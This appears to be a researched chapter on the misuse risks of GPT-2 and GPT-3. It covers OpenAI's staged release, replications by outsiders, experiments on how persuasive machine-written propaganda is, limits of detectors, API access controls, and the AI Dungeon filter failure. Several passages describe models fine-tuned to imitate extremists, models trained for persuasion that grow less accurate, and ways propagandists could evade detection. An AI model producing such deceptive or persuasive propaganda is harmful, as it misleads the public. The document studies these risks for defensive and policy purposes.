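Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, including a small number who openly planned it, but no clear case of anyone carrying it out or sharing malicious code. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2's launch, which means that OpenAI's own announcement had probably prompted much of it. By November there was some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but still no sign of anyone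 writing the software. The researchers concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought.

They were much less sure about the top tier. They thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but notoriously hard to observe, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not reveal which ones or what they had tried.

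How much this silence should have reassured OpenAI depends on how likely its staff were to notice misuse. Suppose, using an invented figure for illustration, that before anyone looked, there was a 20% chance that somebody would misuse GPT-2 in 2019. Out of 100 possible versions of that year, misuse would occur in 20.

If the people watching would catch 70% of cases, they would catch misuse in 14 of the 20 versions of the year in which it happened and miss it in 6. They would see nothing in those 6 or in the 80 versions without misuse, which makes 86 in total. Someone who has watched and seen nothing should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of misuse from 20% to 6 in 86, or about 7%.

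Now suppose that the misuser is a state and that the watchers would catch only 5% of cases. In 100 versions of the year, 20 of which include misuse, they would catch 1 case and miss 19, so they would see nothing in 99 versions. If they see nothing, the chance of misuse is 19 in 99, or about 19%, barely below the original 20%. In general, if *p* is the chance of misuse beforehand and *d* is the chance of detecting it if it happens, the chance of misuse when the watchers see nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), assuming they never raise a false alarm.

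OpenAI did not estimate *d* for any of its tiers. Solaiman and colleagues did not name the forums they watched or say how many posts they read, so nobody else can estimate it with much confidence either. Their conclusions were still roughly reasonable, because they became less worried about amateurs and spammers, whom they had some chance of seeing, and explicitly did not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals.

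OpenAI's evidence was weakest about governments, but that gap matters less for the decision to publish. A government that wanted something like GPT-2 could have trained its own for a trivial sum by military standards, so withholding the weights would hardly have stopped it. A more serious limit is that, until August, people outside OpenAI and its partners had only the two smallest models to misuse, so the fact that little misuse was seen before then is weak evidence about what they would have done with the full model.

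### The replications

In February OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It did not name them, and explained that these conversations were awkward because they involved other organisations' unreleased systems. OpenAI could not find out how far most other efforts had progressed.

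Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had copied the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project, and Google had given him computing time that he estimated was worth around $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a large company hoarding information, and that its secrecy had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and a copy seem "much cooler".

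Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 talked with Leahy for about an hour. Clark described how propagandists might use the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still intended to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, changed his mind. Shlegeris thought that publishing this particular model would do little direct harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then they needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's requests for delay. Leahy withheld his copy.

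Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 probably prevented no misuse. According to *The hacker learns to trust*, a LessWrong post that quotes him at length, the copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published, and Leahy accepted that withholding it was symbolic. The episode does show that OpenAI could influence a stranger who had no obligation to it, though only with an argument about the future of the field and help from someone outside the company.

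On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a working copy of GPT-2. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the dataset by following links from Reddit as OpenAI had done, and estimated that training cost about $50,000. On standard tests of how well a model predicts text, their copy was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. They argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They had tried and failed several times to reach the researchers who built GPT-2.

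Google paid for this project too, while OpenAI was asking other researchers to hold back. Gokaslan told Shevlane that he and Cohen had used about $500,000 worth of computing time, most of it wasted on further attempts after their first and best model. He thought a patient person could have trained one for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to encourage papers that used its chips, because it was competing with the chipmaker Nvidia. At first, Google's chips were by far the easiest way to train a model of this kind. According to Gokaslan, Google asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

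OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nearly nine months, but the Brown copy was available for the last 75 days of that time, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of its own. Shevlane concludes that staged release was a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something comparable to the full GPT-2. The Brown copy came out just over six months after the announcement.

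A six-month delay could prevent harm only if some people would have misused the model in that time and could not train their own. Needing $50,000 to train one would have stopped most pranksters and many spammers, but no government. Solaiman and colleagues likewise judged that staged release mainly affected the low and middle tiers of potential misusers, whom OpenAI had monitored and found to be doing very little. With hindsight, the delay probably prevented only a small amount of harm. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and a short wait to find out was reasonable. The wait was never going to last long, because the cost of training fell so quickly. By June 2024, a model of this class cost around $20 to train (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

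### The argument over the release in 2019

Many critics had told OpenAI that copying would be easy. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. OpenAI replied, as it had at the start, that a delay could be useful without being permanent. Both sides were partly right, since small teams did copy the model but nobody published a full-size copy for six months.

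This complaint reflected a disagreement about whether researchers could or should control what happened to their work. A senior researcher at a large industrial laboratory told Shevlane that he could not imagine a model he had built being bad for the world on balance, because knowledge was always a net benefit. Others accepted that AI could do harm but thought that governments had to deal with it. Salesforce's researchers made a similar argument based on costs. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, about five times the figure the Brown students had given in August, while adapting a published model to a new task could cost as little as $3. Since so much happened after publication, they argued, the responsibility should not fall on the original developer. A member of OpenAI's policy team argued the opposite, that if training is expensive and adapting is cheap, the developer's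 decision to publish is the last point at which anyone has much control. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, at least for models that few others can afford to train.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more concerned about harm to research. It argued that private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and that the custom of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share it. If OpenAI made withholding respectable, EFF argued, others would follow. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model. It also objected to OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers publish a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. GPT-2 had no outside maker to notify and no fix to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication.

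OpenAI met some of these objections. It signed up its four partners, published a large set of sample texts for people working on detection, and eventually released everything except the full dataset and the training code. It did not accept that AI researchers were always the right people to assess the danger. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with technical questions such as detection, but had no idea how someone might use the model to bring down a government in East Africa, whereas experts on disinformation did. This is a fair point, but it is also a reason to give more social scientists access, and OpenAI gave it to only a handful. Shevlane thinks the scheme would have been stronger with a better way for outsiders to study the model.

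EFF also complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. The August report was much more serious, but it appeared six months after the decision it was supposed to justify.

Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), questioned whether secrecy was the right response to the danger GPT-2 posed. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. He argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its capabilities as widely known as possible. If OpenAI thought the public needed time to adjust, he wrote, it should commit to a release date in the near future.

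OpenAI agreed that people needed to become more sceptical of what they read online, and presented the delay as time for them to do so. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media was easier to generate, and people relied more heavily on social media for the truth, than ever before. Zhang's argument also works better for a single startling fake than for fakes in bulk. Someone who knows that a program can write restaurant reviews still cannot tell which of 200 reviews it wrote. His suggestion of a fixed date was good, though, and would also have answered much of EFF's complaint.

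The most damaging accusation was that OpenAI had limited the release for publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to generate media hype. OpenAI had made the accusation more plausible by letting a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could, and by ending its announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI replied that its approach was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

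Shevlane explains that such an accusation was almost unavoidable, because a laboratory that holds a model back has to argue that the model can do something new and powerful, and researchers hear that as a claim to scientific credit. University researchers already resented how well industrial laboratories marketed their papers. GPT-2's measured lead was also often small. One researcher noted that it beat the previous best score on a test using Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, and joked that this made it dangerous. Some worried that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and then to funding cuts for the whole field.

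Cameron's account supports part of the accusation. OpenAI did want attention, and it wanted to act before Google. But by his account, it wanted that attention for a debate about publication, and it expected a hostile reception. A company interested only in headlines would also have had little reason to spend the following months negotiating with partners and reading extremist forums.

OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter model in August is stronger evidence of its sincerity than its release of the full model in November. By November anyone could download the Brown students' copy, and Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision. OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, two days before the Brown students published theirs, when no full-size copy was public. But it already knew of more than five private copies, so it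 had good reason to think that its lead would not last.

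## Experiments on how useful the models were for deception

Starting in 2019, researchers tested whether people would believe text written by GPT-2 and its successors. OpenAI helped with the early tests. The researchers found that readers often believed the text and seldom recognised it as machine-written. Testing whether such text would do any harm was much harder.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

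Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and her collaborator Miles McCain ran the first tests in the summer of 2019. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. From 20 attempts by the 355-million-parameter version, which anyone could already download, they chose the three that seemed most convincing. About 500 people recruited online then read the two original paragraphs, followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real article.

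Of those who read the best of the three stories, 72% found it credible. The figure was 58% for the worst story and 83% for the real article, according to *Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of the piece in which Kreps and McCain announced their results. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 story said the same. Solaiman and colleagues put the average credibility of hand-picked stories from this model at about 66%. For the two larger models it was about 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article.

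Even the chosen stories contained glaring mistakes. One put a real congressman, Ted Lieu, in charge of a committee that does not exist. Another gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The rejected stories were worse, and one changed the subject to making an Easter cake. These examples come from the appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the journal article that Kreps and McCain later wrote about their experiments.

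The survey was a fairly easy test for GPT-2, because the ship seizure had really happened and everyone first read two genuine paragraphs about it. Kreps and McCain imagined a propagandist who would write a false opening and leave GPT-2 to fill in the details, but their survey did not use a false opening. It showed that GPT-2 could pad out a real news story without most readers objecting, but not that it could make people believe in an event that never happened.

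A spammer would have no time to choose stories by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up with unselected stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

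The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The gap between the two largest was small enough to be chance. The full model seemed to produce more excellent stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving perfect marks compared with 14 for the 774-million model, but that difference could easily be chance too. OpenAI cited these results when it released the full model in November. By this measure, its release of the 774-million model in August had mattered more, and Kreps and McCain did not write up the follow-up until October.

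Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected they were reading fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. The readers were better educated than Americans in general, so they were probably, if anything, a little harder to fool.

The finding that matters most for judging the danger, reported in the journal article by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), is that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy. Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had given the others early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. The study was therefore not fully independent, but this result gave little support to OpenAI's case for caution.

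In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain warned against taking much comfort from findings of this kind. They pointed out that the Russian agency behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 American election wanted to harden opinions people already held. A flood of false stories might also make people stop listening to the news. Both effects are plausible, but a survey that shows each person a single story cannot detect either.

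### Extremist text and fake reviews

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied a different risk, that extremists would use GPT-2 to produce propaganda in bulk. Its researchers collected four sets of writing, from the far right, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They generated about 50 texts with each copy, then counted distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic, to see whether the texts matched the ideology that copy was trained on.

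The copies mostly did, and they quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources. The positions they took were sometimes inconsistent when a source had set out an opponent's arguments to rebut them. One far-right copy argued for the other side for several lines before it switched back.

In 2020 the same centre tried GPT-3, with access from OpenAI, and found it considerably better. VentureBeat reported that the researchers no longer needed to fine-tune the model because a short prompt was enough. According to OODA Loop, they thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model. They also recommended a survey to test whether people would find such text believable. After two studies, the centre had good evidence that the models could imitate extremists but no evidence on whether the imitations would recruit anyone.

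Fake reviews were a smaller danger, but perhaps a more likely one. Solaiman and colleagues described an experiment by Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 to write convincing reviews in the style of Yelp and Amazon. OpenAI had published that version on the first day of GPT-2's release, so holding back the larger models would not have helped much against this kind of deception.

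### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise machine-written text. In May 2019 it published a simple classifier that labelled texts as human-written or machine-written based on how often words and pairs of words appeared in them. The test used an equal mix of both, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2, but only 74% on text from the largest. For the November release, OpenAI built a more accurate detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa. It was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text.

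Both figures depend on how the user sets up GPT-2. When OpenAI made the model choose each word from only the 40 most probable, the simple classifier's accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. But human readers found this restricted text the hardest to spot, according to research by Ippolito and colleagues that Solaiman and colleagues cite. A propagandist who chose the setting that best fooled readers would therefore have made the text easier for software to catch. Fine-tuning the model made detection by software harder, and lowered a detector's accuracy to 76% in one of OpenAI's tests.

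A detector with 95% accuracy is much less useful when synthetic text is rare. Suppose that 1% of texts are synthetic and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human-written texts. Out of a million texts, it correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic ones and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged texts are synthetic. In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are synthetic and *a* is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flagged texts that are synthetic is *ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)).

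| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged texts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. Half the texts in its test of the November detector were synthetic, and under those conditions about 95% of flagged texts would be synthetic. On social media, where a much smaller share of texts was synthetic, most of the texts the same detector flagged would have been written by people.

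A figure of 1% is reasonably realistic for the early years. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) examined 3,074 news sites and classified 1.07% of their January 2022 articles as machine-written. That estimate also came from a detector, which probably flagged some human-written articles by mistake.

Middlebury's researchers found a use for a weak detector. They tested Grover, the University of Washington's model for writing and spotting fake news, on text from their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. It missed most of the synthetic text but rarely flagged human writing. Grover was therefore nearly useless for judging a single post, but quite informative about an account with a thousand posts. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, an honest account of that size should produce about one flag, so twenty would be good reason to investigate.

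Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely more on other evidence, such as how quickly someone typed a message or how many accounts shared an internet address. Websites already used these clues against human spammers, and the clues do not become weaker as language models improve.

### GPT-3 and the people who tried to spot it

OpenAI tested human readers again for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The researchers took 25 headlines from a news website and had models of different sizes write a roughly 200-word article for each. A program selected the articles so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans read either the real article or the model's version under each headline and judged whether a person or a machine had written it.

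Readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model that OpenAI included to check that they were paying attention. Their accuracy fell to 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, 55% for a version with 13 billion parameters and 52% for the full model, barely better than guessing. Accuracy for the full model was the same when OpenAI repeated the test with articles of about 500 words. Only 12% of judgements were correct for the most deceptive article, which described a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage.

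These readers knew that a machine had written some of the articles, so people who were not looking for synthetic text would probably have done no better. But the test did not show that GPT-3's articles would mislead anyone, because readers can mistake a dull and accurate article for a journalist's work without harm, and can believe an article even when they recognise it as a machine's.

In 2021 CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* looked more directly at disinformation. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. It was good at turning a headline into a full story, particularly after fine-tuning, and reasonably good at rewriting a news report to favour one side. It also easily imitated the style of the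 QAnon conspiracy theory, though CSET did not know how followers would respond. For messages aimed at particular groups, and for messages meant to change people's minds, a person wrote the model's prompts and chose from its output.

The last of these jobs produced the most striking result, in a survey of around 1,700 people (Infosecurity Magazine, 2021). Some of them read five short messages against American sanctions on China that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers selected. Those who read the messages were twice as likely to oppose sanctions as those who did not. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) puts the increase at only 50% compared with a control group. CSET's own summary, which is the better source, reports a doubling, but both figures show a large effect.

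The Next Web (2021) objected to the press coverage of this study because GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own. That was true, and CSET had said much the same. But this limitation is not very reassuring, because a government running a disinformation campaign can hire people to edit the model's output. A more serious problem was that nobody knew how long the effect would last, as Micah Musser of CSET acknowledged. The sanctions result also did not show whether GPT-3 was more persuasive than a person paid to write propaganda.

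### Comparing the model with real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing comparison in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* They found six English-language articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had the model write three new versions. They then asked 8,221 Americans how much they agreed with the six main points. Each person first answered for four of the points without reading anything, then for the other two after reading an article on each.

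Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim. This rose to 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the point they were supposed to, and without them the difference between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant. When Goldstein and colleagues allowed for a person improving the prompts or choosing the best of the three versions, GPT-3's articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

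This seems to contradict Kreps and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's stories barely changed anyone's views, but the two studies used different models and asked different questions. Kreps and colleagues asked about broad matters, such as people's overall opinion of North Korea, after a single news story. Goldstein and colleagues asked whether people agreed with the exact claim that an article had just made. It is much easier to get someone to accept a claim such as "Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a border wall" than to change how they feel about a country. CSET's result on sanctions is harder to explain this way because it concerned a policy, although each person had read five arguments written to persuade them.

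In this comparison, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the ones propagandists already had, so the main benefit to a propagandist was cheaper writing. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) makes a stronger claim in its title. In that study, people read tweets from GPT-3 and real ones, and judged which were true and which came from a machine. But tweets are short, and CSET had found GPT-3 strongest at short messages.

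Recent experiments test chatbots that argue with one person at a time, which GPT-2 could not do competently. PsyPost described research led by Kobi Hackenburg in which models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts and statistics, which worked better than emotional appeals. The models also became less accurate as the researchers trained them to be more persuasive. By January 2026, researchers had found that models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026).

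These results make the original worry seem more plausible than many of OpenAI's critics thought, though it would be hindsight to hold them against a laboratory that published a much weaker model in 2019. Hackenburg also found that, with the right fine-tuning, a small model on modest hardware could be as persuasive as GPT-4. A company that tests only the finished version of an open-weight model before releasing it may therefore underestimate what other people can make of it.

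### Reaching an audience

All these experiments delivered the text to people who had agreed to read it, whereas a real propagandist has to find readers first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is based on this distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. It compares the cost of persuading voters through chatbots with the cost of ordinary campaigning.

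Goldstein and colleagues' figures imply that if 10,000 people each read one piece of real propaganda, about 2,300 more of them would agree with its claim than if they had read nothing. With GPT-3's articles the number would be about 1,910. A propagandist could make up the difference by getting GPT-3's articles to roughly 2,000 more readers. Writing another thousand articles would achieve little if only the same 10,000 people saw them. These numbers are too high for real life, where people skim articles, doubt the source and forget what they have read.

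The CSET researchers also thought that distribution was a serious obstacle. Spreading messages widely enough to be noticed takes many social media accounts, which a language model does not supply. CSET advised defenders to target fake accounts and the rest of a campaign's infrastructure, because they had little hope of recognising machine-written text. Running a model as large as GPT-3 was also too expensive for a lone hacker in 2021, though not for a powerful state.

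Breaking Defense mentioned another campaign from about the same time. The security company Mandiant had found hundreds of fake accounts, apparently Chinese, operating in seven languages across 30 social media platforms and more than 40 other websites. The campaign tried and failed to start protests in the United States over COVID-19, which shows that a large operation with plenty of text and accounts can still achieve little. CSET did not link the campaign to AI.

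However, cheaper writing can also make distribution easier. Russia's interference in the 2016 election took the work of hundreds of people, and a model that did most of the writing would free many of them for other jobs. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could spend the savings on fake accounts and on news websites that hide their links to a state. A model can also word the same message in many ways, so that investigators can no longer connect the accounts posting it by looking for copied text. None of these experiments measured how much easier distribution would become.

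Evidence of actual misuse accumulated slowly. For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI consulted professional analysts who follow skilled groups, such as those working for governments. The analysts had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not yet be worth much investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and because it was still hard to control what they wrote. OpenAI gave the example of a social media bot that writes nonsense only 1% of the time but still needs somebody to read everything it produces. In 2021 Musser said it would not surprise him if disinformation campaigns had begun using language models, but that there was no good way to know.

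Clearer signs came after 2022. *Machine-Made Media* found that the number of misinformation sites with at least one apparently synthetic article rose from 110 to 179. It also searched more than 15 million articles for phrases that chatbots use when they refuse a request or describe themselves, and found them in 570 articles on 280 sites. Such phrases are better evidence of machine writing than a detector's classification, but they reveal only the most careless publishers and do not show that the articles were false or that anyone read them.

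Goldstein and colleagues wrote that by 2024 companies and outside researchers had begun to uncover covert propaganda campaigns that used AI. The campaigns confirmed that OpenAI had been right in 2019 about what some people would want to do with language models. They are weaker evidence that releasing a model causes harm, because the people behind them might otherwise have hired writers and reached the same audience. A laboratory is also much more likely to catch people who use a model on its own servers than people who have downloaded the weights.

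The elections of 2023 and 2024 were the first large test of AI's influence after chatbots became widely available. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in them, and many people had predicted that AI would distort the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that other things mattered far more, including politicians' willingness to lie. One reason it gives is that persuading people on a large scale is difficult with any tool. The models available by then were much better than GPT-2, so it is hard to believe that GPT-2 could have swayed an election in 2019, even if OpenAI had released the full model from the start.

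## What restricted access to GPT-3, Codex and DALL·E 2 revealed

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model. From June 2020, it could watch customers use a language model instead of relying on surveys and forum posts. Over the next two years, its staff found a good deal of misuse, much of it in forms they had not expected to be common. They took about nine months to notice a serious problem in a game the company had been advertising.

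### Why OpenAI chose an API

In answers published with its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the model itself. First, selling the technology "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". Second, the models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have made much use of the weights, while small businesses could afford to rent access. Third, OpenAI was concerned about misuse. It could not predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time".

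The models' large size was a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights, which it could have released as well. Only revenue and the risk of misuse explain that.

Shevlane developed the argument about misuse into a general case for what he called "structured access", in which the developer restricts how people use a system and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. His main example, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, is GPT-3. Staged release had tried to avoid the Collingridge dilemma, and he presents structured access as another way to do so, because the developer can still withdraw or narrow access after learning of harm.

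Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI study how people used the model it was worried about, not just smaller versions of it. Outside researchers tested GPT-3 for bias and truthfulness by sending it text and examining the replies, and OpenAI later let users fine-tune it.

Shevlane acknowledged that researchers could not examine the inside of the model and that OpenAI alone decided which uses to permit. He suggested having a neutral third party make those decisions, and thought governments might eventually rule out some uses. Neither happened with GPT-3 in these years, so its safety depended on which uses OpenAI chose to forbid and how hard it looked for violations.

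### What a developer had to do

In 2020, developers who wanted to try GPT-3 filled in a form about their background and reasons, then joined a waiting list of tens of thousands. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, OpenAI admitted people in batches and monitored what they did. ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* adds that staff vetted applicants manually.

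Developers who were given access could experiment, but they needed a second approval to launch a product. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It also asked how "open-ended" the product was, meaning how easily someone could use it to produce large amounts of whatever text they liked. A blank page that continues any text is far more open-ended than a program that summarises invoices. Developers could improve their chances of approval by restricting the topic, filtering the output or having a person check it. The review also helped OpenAI plan how much computing power it would need, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers.

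After launch, OpenAI limited how often each customer could send requests and set quotas on the total amount of text. It also capped the length of each output and required most customers to filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required people who posted GPT-3's writing online to read it first and say clearly that AI had produced it. OpenAI had asked much the same of GPT-2's users, but with GPT-3 it could cut off anyone who didn't comply.

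Losing access was the main penalty. OpenAI said it would remove customers for harassment, spam, deception, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking popular support), or if their products did too little to stop misuse by their own users. In February 2021 it clarified that nobody could use GPT-3 to build a generator of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). This ban was sensible, because CSET's researchers reported a few months later that GPT-3 was best at writing short messages on a single theme.

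### The misuse OpenAI found

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers two years of operation. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and for people using Codex, its code-writing model, to produce malware. Its staff found a much wider range of misuse, including spam advertising dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies with its models. They had not anticipated some kinds of misuse at all, and had expected others on a smaller scale.

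The most informative result came from OpenAI's test of its cap on output length. OpenAI had introduced the cap because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and a model that could write only short passages seemed less useful to them. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. Staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk. OpenAI told other developers about the result but published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the trial was or how small an effect it could have detected.

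OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have for a product, having regarded the model as an internal research project while building it. It said, too, that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. These admissions are more credible than the rest of the account because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from inventing them.

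"Hundreds" is hard to interpret without a total. VentureBeat reported that in March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications. If an "actor" was a developer, 300 actors among 30,000 developers, for example, would be 1%. If an actor was anyone who used one of those applications, the share would be far smaller. OpenAI did not define the word or say how long these actors had been active before it stopped them. It said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents later that year.

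The cases OpenAI caught also do not show which kinds of misuse were most common, because some kinds are easier to detect than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 spammers and 200 propagandists were using GPT-3. Staff might catch half of the spammers, who repeat themselves and include links, but only 5% of the propagandists, whose writing looks like ordinary political opinion. OpenAI would then see 100 spammers and 10 propagandists, and spam would look ten times as common as propaganda even though the two were equally common. OpenAI had good evidence that spam was a bigger problem than it had expected, but much weaker evidence that influence operations were rare.

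The controls also affected who sought access. A government propagandist was unlikely to apply to an American company, describe the project and wait for approval. The misuse OpenAI observed came from people who had got past its checks or had reached GPT-3 through someone else's product. OpenAI could not tell from this what people would have done with the model weights.

### AI Dungeon

The best-documented failure of these controls involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by Latitude, a small company in Utah. A player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 with GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had published the month before. The game attracted 100,000 players within the month. In July 2020, Latitude added GPT-3 after getting early access from OpenAI.

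Latitude's game AI Dungeon was risky by OpenAI's own criteria because players could steer the story almost anywhere. OpenAI still used the game in its marketing and did not make Latitude use the filters it required of most customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

In AI Dungeon's first months, players noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they complained about it online. OpenAI said it learned in April 2021, from a new monitoring system, that some players were prompting the game to write such stories. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives a different account, in which Latitude, the game's developer, found stories that players had published and told OpenAI about them. In both accounts the companies acted only in 2021, although anyone reading the game's forums could have found the problem much earlier.

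OpenAI then demanded quick action. Latitude says it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the violence found in any fantasy game, or build its own very quickly. It feared that OpenAI would cut it off. On 26 April it switched on its own filter without telling players, as Utah Business reported.

The filter worked badly. One player complained that it reacted to the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Another player's character, a mother, could not hug her children goodbye, according to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. Players also posted examples of stories the filter should have caught but missed. Latitude let the system ban people automatically, and it banned some who had done nothing wrong.

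Some players were banned over text that GPT-3 had written. Latitude had fine-tuned its model on stories that included unsafe material, and when it removed those stories and trained a new version, the game still produced such scenes. Latitude concluded that OpenAI's training data contained similar material. These bans were one consequence of the light filtering that OpenAI admitted to in 2022.

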